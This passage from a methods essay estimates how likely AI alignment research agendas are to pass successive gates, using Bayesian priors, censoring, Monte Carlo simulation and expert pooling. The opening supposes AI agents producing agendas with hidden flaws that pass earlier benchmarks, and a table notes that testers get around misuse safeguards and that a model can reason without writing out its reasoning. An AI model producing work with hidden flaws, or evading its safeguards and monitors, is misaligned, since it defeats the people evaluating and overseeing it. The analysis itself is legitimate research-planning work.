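AI labour could also make the old rates wrong at gates where nobody uses it. Suppose 100 agendas would normally reach adversarial testing and 30 would survive. AI agents then produce another 100 that score just as well on the earlier benchmarks but have hidden flaws. If the testers catch all 100 flawed agendas, the pass rate halves to 15%, even though the same 30 survive. If they catch only 50, the recorded pass rate rises to 40%, and 50 of the 80 recorded successes are false.

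## Starting from ignorance and updating on a few outcomes

An analyst who trusts neither the experts nor any reference class can start from a prior meant to express ignorance and update it on the few outcomes alignment research has produced. Statisticians have proposed several such priors. They usually give similar answers at a single gate, but the choice of prior matters much more once the analyst multiplies the probabilities for several gates.

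### Two standard priors

The simplest prior is the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), which was also the starting point for the drug data. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), gives more weight to pass rates near 0 and 1. Under it, there is a 41% chance that the pass rate is below 0.1 or above 0.9, compared with 20% under the uniform prior. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) links this shape to the idea that many events are almost certain to happen or almost certain not to.

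After *a* passes in *n* attempts, the mean of the updated distribution is

(*a* + *k*) / (*n* + 2*k*)

where *k* is 1 for the uniform prior and ½ for the Jeffreys prior. It is as though the analyst had already seen *k* passes and *k* failures. If one agenda in three passes, the uniform prior gives 2/5 = 0.40 and the Jeffreys prior gives 1.5/4 = 0.375.

The gap is wider when nothing has passed. After three failures the means are 0.20 and 0.125, so the choice of prior changes the path probability by more than a third. Setting *k* to zero gives the Haldane prior, whose mean is the observed share. Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, objects that this prior follows the data too closely, since a single pass would make the analyst certain that every later agenda will pass.

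### How the number of stages decides the answer

Before any data arrive, a uniform prior gives each gate a mean pass probability of 0.5. The path probability is then 12.5% for three gates and 1.6% for six, even if the analyst has only divided the same research more finely. The portfolio formula gives 18 agendas for three gates and 147 for six.

Much of this effect comes from treating the gates as unrelated. Suppose the analyst is just as ignorant but thinks all the gates share one unknown pass rate. Averaging *p*^*m* over a uniform prior gives a path probability of 1/(*m* + 1) for *m* gates.

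| Number of gates | Separate uniform prior at each gate | One uniform prior shared by all gates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 25% |
| 4 | 6.25% | 20% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 14.3% |

Both columns express ignorance, yet at six gates they differ by a factor of nine.

Bernard describes the same problem with a bag of marbles. Somebody draws six marbles, and one is red. If the only categories are "red" and "other", the uniform prior gives a 2/8 (25%) chance that the next marble is red. If the analyst splits "other" into "blue" and "green", the chance falls to 2/9 (22%). The embedding principle requires the chance of red to stay the same however the other marbles are categorised, and both the uniform and the Jeffreys priors violate it.

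With plentiful data, splitting a gate in two barely changes the estimated chance of passing it. If 36 of 100 agendas pass, a uniform prior gives a mean of 0.363. If the gate is split so that 60 pass the first half and 36 of those pass the second, a uniform prior on each half gives 0.357 overall. The difference is larger when data is scarce, which is much closer to the situation in alignment research. If one of three agendas passes, the mean is 0.40, but it falls to 0.30 if the gate is split so that two pass the first half and one of those passes the second.

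A simple fix is to choose the probability of passing every gate first, then give the gates equal probabilities that multiply to it. An analyst who expects 5% of new agendas to pass every gate would use 0.47 for each of four gates or 0.61 for each of six. The number of gates then doesn't affect the overall probability, but the analyst still needs a basis for the 5%.

### Adding a little information

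Davidson faced a similar problem when forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. He treated each year of research since 1956 as a trial that might succeed. A uniform prior would have implied a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten years, which is absurd for such an ambitious project. The ten-year figure also depended on the length of a trial. It was 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials.

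His alternative, a semi-informative prior, starts from a more sensible chance of success on the first trial, 1/*N*, chosen using common sense and rough reference classes. The analyst also chooses a number of virtual successes, *v*, which controls how fast the estimate falls. After *n* failures, the chance of success on the next trial is

1 / (*N* + *n*/*v*)

The uniform prior corresponds to *N* = 2 and *v* = 1, so 64 years of failure reduce the annual chance of success from 1/2 to 1/66. Davidson's central choice was *N* = 300, which already makes early success unlikely, so the same 64 failures reduce the chance only from 1/300 to 1/364.

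Davidson also modelled success as requiring several separate achievements. He adjusted each version to give the same chance of success in the first hundred years. With his central first-trial probability, the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4.2% with one achievement, 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. These differences are small compared with those in the table above because he had fixed the hundred-year probability in advance. But he assumed nothing about how many achievements remained, whereas an alignment analyst usually has some idea of which gates an agenda has passed.

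The method's weak point is the first-trial probability. Davidson called his own arguments for it fairly weak and thought reasonable people could differ by at least a factor of three in either direction. A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* went further, arguing that a "first trial" has no clear meaning, let alone a sensible probability. That objection is weaker for a pipeline, where a trial can be one agenda's attempt at one gate. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* presents the method as useful mainly for checking more detailed models, which may share the same errors. An analyst could likewise use it to check whether the product of four gate estimates is believable.

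### Problems of unknown difficulty

The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt doesn't use stages. He assumes that a problem has a fixed difficulty, meaning the total effort needed to solve it, and that nobody knows this figure even to the nearest factor of ten. He spreads the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale up to some limit *U*, so a difficulty between $1 million and $10 million is as likely as one between $10 million and $100 million.

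Suppose people have already spent *x* without success. That rules out every difficulty below *x*. The remaining range has a logarithmic length of ln(*U*/*x*), and doubling the effort covers ln 2 of it, so

chance that doubling past effort succeeds = ln 2 / ln(*U*/*x*)

The chance is 15% if the problem might take up to 100 times the effort so far, 10% if the limit is 1,000 times, and 5% if it is a million times. In a follow-up, Cotton-Barratt points out that the logarithm reduces the effect of errors in the limit. This helps because the limit is mostly guesswork.

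The estimate also depends on the choice of a logarithmic scale. In the 1,000-fold case, an analyst who spread the probability evenly over the effort itself would get 1/999, or about 0.1%, which is a hundredth of the logarithmic estimate, though both analysts could say they were ignorant of the difficulty. Cotton-Barratt defends the logarithmic scale by saying that he means the model for problems where no tenfold range of difficulty deserves more than about a 30% chance. An even spread on the ordinary scale would put 90% of the probability in the top tenfold range, so it would not represent ignorance about the order of magnitude.

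He also considers a Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit and follows from assuming no knowledge of the scale. But it needs a parameter for how quickly the probability tails off, which most people would find harder to estimate than an upper limit.

Neither version allows for a problem that nobody can solve. The follow-up therefore includes a probability that the problem is solved by the time effort reaches the limit. Suppose an analyst starts with a 50% chance that an alignment problem is soluble within a millionfold range of effort, and researchers cover the first thousandfold without success. The chance that it is soluble within the range falls to one in three. The chance that doubling the effort works is then 3.3%, compared with 10% if the problem were certain to be soluble within the range.

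Cotton-Barratt also warns that a single sub-question may account for nearly all of a problem's difficulty. If adversarial testing is the hard part of alignment, an agenda that has passed the first two gates may have made little progress towards a solution.

### Reporting a range

The statistician Peter Walley proposed using many priors at once. His imprecise Dirichlet model, which Bernard explains, fixes the pseudo-count *s* but allows the prior mean to take any value, and reports the lowest and highest results:

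*a* / (*n* + *s*) to (*a* + *s*) / (*n* + *s*)

Adding *s* imaginary failures to the data gives the lower figure, and adding *s* imaginary passes instead gives the upper one. With no data, the range is 0 to 1. Bernard suggests an *s* of 1 or 2. After one pass and two failures, the range is 0.25 to 0.5 with *s* = 1 and 0.2 to 0.6 with *s* = 2.

A range of probabilities, unlike a single number, can distinguish ignorance from balanced evidence. Under a uniform prior, the next agenda has a 50% chance of passing both before any attempt and after 100 passes in 200 attempts. Walley's model gives a range of 0% to 100% before any attempt and 49.5% to 50.5% after the 200.

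The model also satisfies the embedding principle, so an analyst who follows one group of agendas from start to finish gets the same range for the whole path however many gates there are. This no longer holds if the analyst applies the model separately at each gate and multiplies the results. A range of 0.2 to 0.6 at each of four gates becomes 0.16% to 13% for the path, so a 90% chance that at least one agenda succeeds could require anywhere from 17 to 1,438 agendas. That range reflects how little the analyst knows, but it is too wide to help a funder much.

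*A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) concludes that the model with *s* = 2 updates too fast when an event has never occurred. For example, an analyst who expected a 30% pass rate and then saw eight failures would lower that estimate to 6% with *s* = 2, but only to 17% with *s* = 10. One remedy is to let *s* vary over a range as well.

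Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues (2009), in *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance*, found a more serious problem. If there is any chance of recording a pass as a failure and a failure as a pass, the range stays at 0 to 1 no matter how much data arrives. The set of priors includes some under which every agenda is almost certain to pass. A correctly recorded failure would refute these priors, but if records can be wrong, every recorded failure can be attributed to error. The same is true of recorded passes under priors that make every agenda almost certain to fail.

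This problem applies to alignment gates because they are easy to misjudge. The analyst can avoid it by excluding extreme priors, for instance by requiring a prior mean between 0.1 and 0.9. One clearly recorded pass in three attempts then gives an estimated pass probability of 0.24 to 0.56. But the analyst is no longer starting from ignorance, which Piatti and colleagues doubt anyone can do in real applications.

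### Eight agendas

Nobody seems to keep a public record of which gates alignment agendas have passed. Arb Research describes each agenda's aims but not its progress, and its reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry. The gates in this table are therefore inferences from published accounts, and other analysts could reasonably change several of them. Sparse autoencoders are tools that break a model's internal activity into separate, interpretable concepts.

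| Agenda | Furthest gate passed by December 2026 | Second gate (frontier-scale model) | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback (RLHF) | Fourth, skipping the third | Passed | Dung and Mai: in wide use, but no current method reliably prevents unsafe outputs |
| Safeguards that detect and block misuse | Fourth, skipping the third | Passed | Anthropic: in use, but testers still find ways around them |
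| Monitoring of written reasoning | First, perhaps second | Unclear | Lindsey: a newer model solves more problems without writing out its reasoning |
| Sparse autoencoders | First | Unfinished | Google DeepMind: most interpretability techniques struggle with large models acting as agents |
| Full explanation of networks | First | Unfinished | Lindsey: Anthropic's team has shifted to nearer-term work |
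| Debate | First | Unfinished | Dung and Mai: no known state-of-the-art system trained with it |
| Iterated amplification | First | Unfinished | Dung and Mai: as for debate |
| Automated alignment research | First | Unfinished | *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*: success on known failures |

The evidence on debate and amplification dates from 2025, so the table could have missed a later success.

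The second gate provides the most evidence. Two agendas have passed it, none has clearly failed, one is unclear and five are unfinished. Using only the two clear results, the uniform prior gives a mean of 0.75, the Jeffreys prior 0.83, and Walley's model a range of 0.5 to 1. Counting the unclear result as a failure lowers the uniform prior's mean to 0.60, while counting it as a pass raises it to 0.80. The label given to that one result therefore changes the estimate more than the choice between the two standard priors does.

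The evidence for the other gates is worse. All eight agendas have passed the first gate, but agendas that fail there rarely become well known enough to appear in such a table. At the third gate, counting RLHF and the safeguards as failures gives a mean of 0.25 and a range of 0 to 0.5. There are no data for the fourth gate. Developers use both methods in released models, but the fourth transition probability applies to agendas that have survived adversarial testing, and neither has. The uniform prior therefore still gives 0.5 there, and Walley's range is still 0 to 1.

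### Unfinished agendas and survivors

An unfinished agenda is a censored observation, meaning the analyst knows only that it has not passed the gate yet. The analyst will overestimate the chance of passing if they drop such agendas and underestimate it if they count them as failures.

The usual solution is to ask how likely the analyst would be to see no pass by now. Let *p* be the chance that an agenda eventually passes, and let *F* be the share of eventual passes that would have happened by this point. An unfinished agenda then contributes a factor of 1 − *pF* to the likelihood. If the analyst leaves out the unclear result, two passes and five unfinished agendas give

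*p*² × (1 − *pF*)⁵

| Share of eventual passes expected by now (*F*) | Mean pass rate with a uniform prior |
|---|---|
| 0 (the same as dropping unfinished agendas) | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 |
| 0.8 | 0.42 |
| 1 (the same as counting them as failures) | 0.33 |

No data set records *F* for alignment. Cotton-Barratt's model could supply a value. In that model, an agenda that has covered half the logarithmic range of possible difficulty has an *F* of 0.5, but the analyst would still have to guess the ends of the range. The five agendas also differ in age. Researchers have had eight years to work on debate, so its *F* should be higher than that of automated research, which has only recently become practical.

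Even if analysts treat unfinished agendas correctly, which agendas got into the table can still bias the pass rate. Suppose the true pass rate at the second gate is 40%, but analysts are three times as likely to hear of an agenda that passed as of one that failed. The recorded rate will be 67%. Dividing the recorded odds by three would give the true odds, but analysts would have to know about the missing failures to make that correction.

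It is better to fix the list before the outcomes are known, as the Clay Institute did with its mathematical problems. Arb Research published its third review in 2025, so an analyst could take every agenda from an early edition and find out what became of each. The list would still leave out ideas that failed before anyone published them, but nobody could have chosen its entries with the results in mind.

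### A bad approach or a hard problem

When an agenda fails, the analyst also has to judge whether the approach was wrong, or whether it was sound and the problem is harder than people thought. Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, models a researcher who cannot tell which. In the model, each approach is either valid or flawed, and only valid ones can succeed. The problem is either easy or hard, and valid approaches succeed faster if it is easy.

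A simplified version with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose each approach has a 50% chance of being valid, and the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. In one funding period, a valid approach succeeds 90% of the time on an easy problem and 10% on a hard one. The funder tries approach A, which fails, and then approach B, which also fails.

| | At the start | After A fails | After B fails too |
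|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the problem is hard | 50% | 63% | 75% |
| Chance that A is valid | 50% | 33% | 38% |
| Chance that another period on A succeeds | 25% | 6.0% | 5.6% |
| Chance that a period on a new approach succeeds | 25% | 20% | 15% |

B's failure makes A more likely to be valid, since A is now more likely to have failed because the problem is hard. A's chance of succeeding in the next period still falls slightly, but a new approach's chance falls much more, so A becomes more attractive relative to a new approach.

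Wu proves that not knowing the difficulty can make it worth returning to an abandoned approach. The best strategy is then to alternate between new approaches and old ones, putting more effort into the existing approaches before each new attempt. If the difficulty is known, it is best to try approaches one after another and never go back. In one of Wu's examples with unknown difficulty, the researcher spends 1.06 units of time on the first approach and the same on the second, then divides effort between the two until time 2.25.

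This is a reason for an alignment analyst not to record an agenda as a failure just because its researchers have moved on. If debate and amplification also disappointed, it would be somewhat more likely that trying to explain networks fully was a sound approach to a hard problem, and someone might reasonably return to it.

But if researchers put enormous effort into a fixed set of approaches and none works, the best explanation is that all of them were flawed. Work on a flawed approach gives no information about the problem's difficulty, so in Wu's model the estimate of difficulty gradually returns to its starting value, and trying something new becomes worthwhile again. The model assumes that approaches are valid or flawed independently of one another, but alignment agendas often share assumptions. If several agendas rest on the same mistaken assumption, their joint failure is weaker evidence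 about an agenda that does not share it.

The same reasoning helps with choosing a pseudo-count. In the example, A's failure lowers the chance for a new approach from 25% to about 20%, as it would under a beta distribution with a pseudo-count of about 3.7. If the difficulty were known, A's failure would not change the estimate, and the pseudo-count would be infinite. The more an analyst blames failures on the particular agenda rather than on the problem, the larger the pseudo-count should be. The uniform prior has a pseudo-count of only two, so using it means treating each agenda's failure as strong evidence against all the others.

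## Carrying the uncertainty through by Monte Carlo simulation

The analyst now has a distribution for each gate, but the formulas for path probability and portfolio size take a single number per gate. A Monte Carlo simulation therefore draws a random value from each distribution, calculates the result, repeats this thousands of times and records the spread of the results.

### The procedure

Suppose the transition probabilities at the four gates follow Beta(3, 2), Beta(2, 3), Beta(1.5, 3.5) and Beta(2.5, 2.5). Their means are the illustrative values of 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5, and each has a pseudo-count of five. Suppose also that each stage lasts between half a year and a year and a half, with every length in that range equally likely. One run then goes as follows:

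1. Draw a transition probability for each gate and a duration for each stage.
2. Multiply the four probabilities to get the path probability, *P*.
3. Put *P* into the portfolio formula, ln(0.1) / ln(1 − *P*), and round up.
4. Add up the durations, weighting each by the chance that an attempt gets that far, and divide by *P* to get the expected wait.
5. Record the results and start again.

Three runs might look like this:

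| Transition probabilities | Durations in years | Path probability | Agendas for a 90% chance | Expected years, one attempt after another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.3, 0.2, 0.6 | 1, 1.5, 0.5, 1 | 2.5% | 91 | 87 |
| 0.5, 0.6, 0.45, 0.7 | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 1 | 9.5% | 24 | 17 |
| 0.8, 0.2, 0.1, 0.3 | 1, 0.5, 1, 1.5 | 0.5% | 479 | 330 |

After many runs, the average path probability settles at 3.6%, the same as before. But 90% of the runs fall between 0.2% and 11.6%, and the median is 2.2%. About two thirds of the runs are below the average, because a few very favourable ones raise it. The portfolio size has a median of about 100 agendas and a 90% range of 19 to about 1,160.

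### Checking the result by hand

The mean and standard deviation of the path probability don't need a computer, so they are a useful test of the code. When the four draws are independent, the mean of their product is the product of their means, 0.036. The same rule applies to the squares. For a beta distribution, the mean of *p*² is

*a*(*a* + 1) / ((*a* + *b*)(*a* + *b* + 1))

which gives:

| Gate | Distribution | Mean of *p* | Mean of *p*² |
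|---|---|---|---|
| Small experiment | Beta(3, 2) | 0.6 | 0.4000 |
| Frontier-scale model | Beta(2, 3) | 0.4 | 0.2000 |
| Adversarial testing | Beta(1.5, 3.5) | 0.3 | 0.1250 |
| Released model | Beta(2.5, 2.5) | 0.5 | 0.2917 |
| Product | | 0.036 | 0.002917 |

The variance is the mean of the square minus the square of the mean:

0.002917 − 0.036² = 0.001621

Its square root is 0.040, so the standard deviation is 4.0 percentage points, slightly more than the mean itself.

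The analyst can also use this to choose the number of runs. The random error in a simulated mean is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, or about 0.18 points after 500 runs and 0.04 after 10,000. *Workshop Report on Methods for R&D Portfolio Analysis and Evaluation* (Bush, Hanes and colleagues, 2020) describes a toy model of energy research in which 500 samples were enough for the same investments to rank highest each time. More runs reduce the simulation's random error, but not the analyst's uncertainty about the gates.

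The average portfolio size and the average wait are much less useful. For a beta distribution, the mean of 1/*p* is (*a* + *b* − 1) / (*a* − 1), which is 2, 4, 8 and 2.67 for the four gates. The average number of attempts needed is the product of these, 171, compared with 28 when the analyst uses the mean probabilities. The average wait rises from 53 years to 280. Runs with tiny path probabilities account for most of the increase. The number of attempts also has infinite variance under these distributions, so even after thousands of runs, one more extreme run can make the simulated average jump. The median and the 90% range are stable, so they are better figures to report.

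### What the average hides from a funder

As with the hopeful and gloomy rows of the first table, the 3.6% average is enough for a single agenda but can badly mislead a funder with a portfolio. Suppose every agenda has the same path probability, either 7% or 0.2%, and the analyst thinks the two are equally likely. The average is still 3.6%, and the formula still gives 63 agendas for a 90% chance of at least one success.

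If the true figure is 7%, 63 agendas have a 99% chance of producing a success. If it is 0.2%, they have a 12% chance. The average is 55%, far below 90%. To reach 90%, the funder needs to find the *N* for which

½ × 0.93^*N* + ½ × 0.998^*N* = 0.1

The funder would need to support 804 agendas. If it knew that the path probability was 7%, 32 would be enough, so almost all of the 804 are there in case the probability is lower.

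The four beta distributions give a less extreme version of the same result. If all the agendas share one unknown set of transition probabilities, 63 agendas have about a 68% chance of producing at least one success, and reaching a 90% chance takes about 260 agendas. Given those probabilities, each agenda still succeeds or fails independently, unlike in Dung and Mai's example of correlated failures.

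The chance of at least one success is higher when the agendas do not all depend on the same unknown probability. In the earlier case of 7% or 0.2%, the funder could split the 63 agendas between two families of methods that rest on different assumptions. If each family has its own path probability, independent of the other's, the chance of at least one success rises from 55% to 73% with the same 63 agendas, and a 90% chance takes 458 agendas rather than 804. Whether two real families of alignment methods are that independent is a matter of judgement, but the gain is large enough that a funder should ask whether they are.

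When results come in, the analyst can also update the simulation by weighting each run by how probable the observed outcome was under that run's assumptions. If all 63 agendas fail in the first version of the example, the chance that the path probability was 0.2% rises from 50% to almost 99%, and the average path probability falls from 3.6% to 0.28%. In practice the analyst would also see which gate each agenda failed at, which is much more informative than the total number of failures.

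### Two loops instead of one

To get these results from a simulation, the analyst has to separate the shared uncertainty from the luck of individual agendas, usually by putting one loop inside another. The outer loop draws a set of transition probabilities. The inner loop holds them fixed, sends 63 imaginary agendas through the gates, deciding each pass or failure at random, and records whether any got through. After many inner runs, the share with at least one success is the portfolio's chance of success under those probabilities. The outer loop then draws a new set.

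In a simple pipeline, the formula 1 − (1 − *P*)^*N* gives the chance of at least one success and can replace the inner loop. The loop is necessary when the rules are more complicated, for instance if the funder stops paying for new agendas after the first success or two agendas compete for the same testers.

It is easy to write code that mistakenly draws new transition probabilities for every agenda instead of once per outer run. Each agenda then gets independent odds, and the simulation gives a 90% chance for 63 agendas, the same as the formula, so eliciting distributions has made no difference. The truth is probably between fully shared and fully independent odds, since agendas share some causes of failure but not all. With these distributions, the chance would then be between 68% and 90%.

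### Draws that move together

The runs so far treat the four gates as independent, but an expert's errors at different gates tend to be correlated. The simulation can account for this using the concordance probabilities from a SHELF interview. The computer draws four normally distributed numbers with the correlations implied by the expert's answers, converts each to a percentile, and takes the value at that percentile of the corresponding gate's beta distribution. This changes which values are drawn together but not the distribution for any gate.

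Suppose each transition probability is equally likely to be a quarter above or a quarter below its illustrative value. If the four gates vary independently, the average path probability is 3.6% and the standard deviation is 1.9 points. If they all move together, the average is 5.0% and the standard deviation is 3.8 points. Drawing them independently when they move together therefore makes the average too low and the range too narrow. Durations may also need to be linked to the transition probabilities, because a gate that is hard to pass is probably also slow to pass. Leaving this out understates the wait in the runs where it is longest.

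Bush and colleagues list correlation between components as one of their unsolved puzzles. An advance in one part of an energy system can make another part cheaper or obsolete, so even the sign of the correlation may be unclear. The same could happen in alignment. A better method for finding flaws would help researchers fix their own agendas before testing, but also help the testers at the third gate.

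### Finding the gate that matters most

Sensitivity analysis measures how much each input contributes to the uncertainty in the result. The simplest method varies one gate's probability at a time and holds the others at their means. Analysts often show the results as a tornado diagram, a bar chart with the widest bar at the top.

| Gate | One standard deviation below and above the mean | Resulting path probability | Share of the variance from this gate alone |
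|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial testing | 0.11 to 0.49 | 1.4% to 5.8% | 31% |
| Frontier-scale model | 0.20 to 0.60 | 1.8% to 5.4% | 20% |
| Released model | 0.30 to 0.70 | 2.1% to 5.1% | 13% |
| Small experiment | 0.40 to 0.80 | 2.4% to 4.8% | 9% |

The last column shows the average percentage by which the variance of the path probability would fall if the analyst learned that gate's true value. These percentages add up to 73%. The other 27% of the variance comes from interactions between gates, which a tornado diagram leaves out because it varies only one gate at a time.

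A gate's contribution to the variance of a product depends on its uncertainty relative to its mean. The first two gates both have a standard deviation of 0.2, but that is a third of the first gate's mean of 0.6 and half of the second's mean of 0.4, so the second contributes more than twice as much. Adversarial testing ranks first because it has the lowest mean and the analyst gave every gate the same pseudo-count. The ranking therefore depends on the widths the analyst chose. If an expert is overconfident about a gate, it will look less important than it is, and attention will go to other gates. Whether a gate is worth paying to study depends on both its share of the variance and whether the answer would change the funder's decision.

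Bush and colleagues found the diagrams most useful for close calls. Two investments in their toy model could have scores so similar that the winner changed from one simulation to the next. A ranked list would hide this, but the diagrams show it as two bars of nearly the same length. They also drew a separate diagram for each expert, which is good practice because an average ranking may not match any expert's view.

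### A precedent in carbon storage

The closest worked precedent is *Expert Elicitation of the Timing and Uncertainty to Establish a Geologic Sequestration*. In it, Moore, Karplus and Morgan estimated how long wells for storing carbon dioxide deep underground take to go from the first plans to routine injection. They had few past cases because the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had approved only six permits for such wells since 2010, all in Illinois.

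They divided the process into six "clearance points", which resemble gates. A developer has to find a site, study its geology while acquiring the rights to the underground space, get a permit from the EPA, deal with any legal challenges, build and test the well, and get final authorisation to inject. Three experts estimated how long each point would take. The interviewers asked for the bounds first, as in SHELF, and showed each expert the finished curve so that the expert could revise it. A simulation then added up the times.

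The mean simulated total was 7.5 years, and 90% of the totals fell between 5.5 and 9.6 years. When Moore and colleagues used only the most optimistic expert at each point, the mean fell to 4.1 years, and when they used only the most pessimistic, it rose to 10.9. The choice of expert therefore affected the total more than anything the main simulation treated as random.

None of the experts felt able to estimate how long it takes to get the rights to the underground space, so Moore and colleagues ran the model with six months and again with 18 months. The mean rose only from 7.4 to 7.6 years, because the developer studies the geology at the same time and has to wait for whichever takes longer. An alignment analyst who cannot find anyone to judge the fourth gate could likewise try a low and a high value and see whether the conclusion changes.

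They also had to set the time for final authorisation themselves. They assumed two to nine months if the permit needed no major changes and nine months to three years if it did. They based the longer range on a single well, which had taken about 30 months. One well is much weaker evidence than the expert judgements, but a reader who saw only the final distribution could not tell that part of it rested on weaker evidence.

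Every project in the study's simulation eventually succeeds, which is not true of real projects or of an alignment pipeline. Four of the six permits belonged to a project that collapsed before anyone built its wells. The simulation estimates how long a successful project takes, so a funder who read the 7.5 years as the wait for a working well would be too optimistic. Moore and colleagues also describe their times as lower bounds for some sites, because they left out pipelines and permits for test wells.

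An earlier project at the US Department of Energy did allow for failure. *Energy sector portfolio analysis with uncertainty* (Milford, Henrion and colleagues, 2021) describes interviews with 167 experts about 36 energy technologies. Each expert gave the probability that research would produce an appreciable advance and a distribution for the size of any such advance. The simulation first drew whether an advance happened and, if so, how large it was. The experts gave separate answers for zero federal research funding, the planned budget and double the planned budget, so the model could estimate what extra money would achieve.

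An alignment model could copy both features, but doing so would take considerable work. The energy project collected 1,304 estimated quantities. An alignment model would need about 560 to cover a probability and a duration for each of four gates across about 70 agendas, and asking about three budgets would triple that. Milford and colleagues chose not to report their numerical findings, which were preliminary and out of date by the time they published, and alignment estimates would probably go out of date faster.

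### Why averaging the draws narrows the range

The 90% range for the carbon wells is narrower than the experts' disagreement would suggest, and it excludes the means for both the optimistic expert (4.1 years) and the pessimistic expert (10.9 years). This is largely because, in each run, Moore and colleagues' simulation drew a time from each of the three experts' distributions and averaged the three.

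Suppose three experts expect a stage to take one, two and six years, and each is uncertain by a standard deviation of half a year. There are at least three ways to combine them:

| Method | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Draw from all three experts and average the draws | 3 years | 0.29 years |
| Average the experts' quantiles | 3 years | 0.5 years |
| Draw from one expert chosen at random | 3 years | 2.2 years |

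The first method treats the experts' estimates as measurements of the same quantity with independent errors, so a high draw from one expert tends to cancel a low draw from another. It produces a distribution centred on three years, which none of the experts thinks likely, and narrower than any expert's own distribution. Their five-year disagreement has no effect on its width. Adding more experts would narrow it further, even if they disagreed just as much.

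Choosing one expert at random in each run preserves the experts' disagreement. This is the simulation's version of the linear pool, and it gives a range that includes all three opinions. The mean is three years whichever method the analyst uses, so comparing means would not show whether the disagreement was preserved.

The optimistic and pessimistic totals, by contrast, give too wide a range, because they assume that the most extreme expert is right at all six points. If the simulation chose an expert independently at each point, it would pick the most optimistic one every time in only one run in 729. But experts' errors may be related across points, as they may be across gates, so this combination could be much more likely than that. A sensible range for the wells is probably wider than 5.5 to 9.6 years, but the published figures aren't enough to work out how much wider.

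For an alignment pipeline, this is another reason to use one expert's figures throughout each run. Bush and colleagues describe averaging either the experts' inputs before the simulation or the results afterwards. Averaging afterwards is safer because the analyst can look at each expert's results first.

### The empty galaxy

The best-known case of a simulation overturning a conclusion drawn from single values concerns the Fermi paradox, the apparent conflict between the enormous number of stars, which seems to make alien civilisations likely, and the lack of any sign of them. People often estimate the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, including the rate at which stars form, the share of habitable planets that develop life and how long a civilisation lasts. Like a pipeline model, the equation could fairly be described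 as "a wonderful way to organize our ignorance", in the words of the astronomer Jill Tarter.

*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) begins with a toy example in which nine unknown factors, each anywhere between 0 and 0.2, multiply to give the chance that a star has a civilisation. Using the middle value of 0.1 for each factor gives a chance of one in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have 100 civilisations on average, and the chance of it being empty would be less than one in 10⁴³. But when Sandberg, Drexler and Ord drew each factor at random from its range, the galaxy was empty in 21% of the runs.

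This has the same structure as the funder's problem, with stars in place of agendas. Chance acts separately on each star, but all the stars share the same nine factors. The average number of civilisations is 100 in both calculations. With single values for the factors, it looks as though so many stars could not all fail to produce a civilisation, but the simulation includes runs in which the shared factors make the odds very poor for every star.

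Sandberg and colleagues then tried two more realistic versions. In the first, they collected published estimates of each factor in the Drake equation, then repeatedly picked one estimate per factor at random and multiplied them. The expected number of civilisations in the galaxy was below one in 30% of the results. In the second, they chose their own distributions to reflect current scientific knowledge. The mean was 27 million civilisations, but the median was 0.32, and 52% of the results were below one. They concluded that an empty galaxy should not surprise anyone, so there is no paradox to explain.

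Fodor argues in *The Fermi Paradox has not been dissolved* that multiplying many uncertain numbers, most of which cannot exceed one, biases the method towards finding that Earth is unique. A commenter replied that multiplying probabilities is not biased. The commenter is right about the mean, which equals the product of the factors' means if the factors are independent. But Fodor is partly right about the median. A very low draw for one factor makes the whole product very low, and a high draw for another can't offset it if that factor was already close to one. The median tends to fall further below the mean as the analyst includes more uncertain factors.

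Fodor's other main objection is harder to answer. The result depends largely on one factor, the share of habitable planets that develop life, and Fodor found that different assumptions about it brought the paradox back. Sandberg and colleagues assumed a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude for the rate at which life begins. They report that this factor can drive the result alone, since setting every other factor to its most optimistic published value still left a 41% chance of fewer than one civilisation. They regard this as a sign that the conclusion is robust, but it also means that anyone who thinks the origin of life is much better understood than they assumed has little reason to accept the conclusion.

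Alignment estimates are far less uncertain than that. With the four beta distributions, the median path probability is 2.2% and the mean is 3.6%, which differ by less than a factor of two, whereas the galaxy's mean and median differ by a factor of more than 80 million. A simulation is therefore likely to change the size of a portfolio, perhaps severalfold, but not to reduce a near-certain chance of success to about 50%. That could still happen if some gate might be practically impossible to pass, but the analyst would have to include that possibility in the distribution explicitly, because a beta distribution with a mean of 0.3 and a pseudo-count of five gives very little probability to a pass rate as low as one in a million.

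### Applying the method to staged arguments about AI

An analyst could apply the same resampling to staged arguments about AI catastrophe, such as Carlsmith's chain of premises, by asking many people for the probability of each premise, picking one answer per premise at random and multiplying them. But a person's answers to different premises are usually related, and picking the answers separately loses that relationship.

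Suppose two people judge an argument with six premises. One gives every premise a 90% chance and the other gives every premise 20%, assuming each time that the earlier premises are true. Multiplying each person's own answers gives 53% and 0.006%, which average to 27%. If the analyst instead picks one of the two answers at random for each premise, the average over many draws is 2.8% and the median is 0.6%. The headline figure therefore depends on how the analyst samples the answers and whether they report the mean or the median.

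The gap between 27% and 2.8% is the same as the gap between pooling whole paths and pooling gate by gate. Resampling mixes different people's answers, which is easier to defend if each answer is a separate guess with its own error than if a person's answers all follow from one general view. The analyst can test this by comparing the average of the resampled products with the average of each person's own product. The two averages should be close if the answers are unrelated, and a large gap is a warning against resampling.

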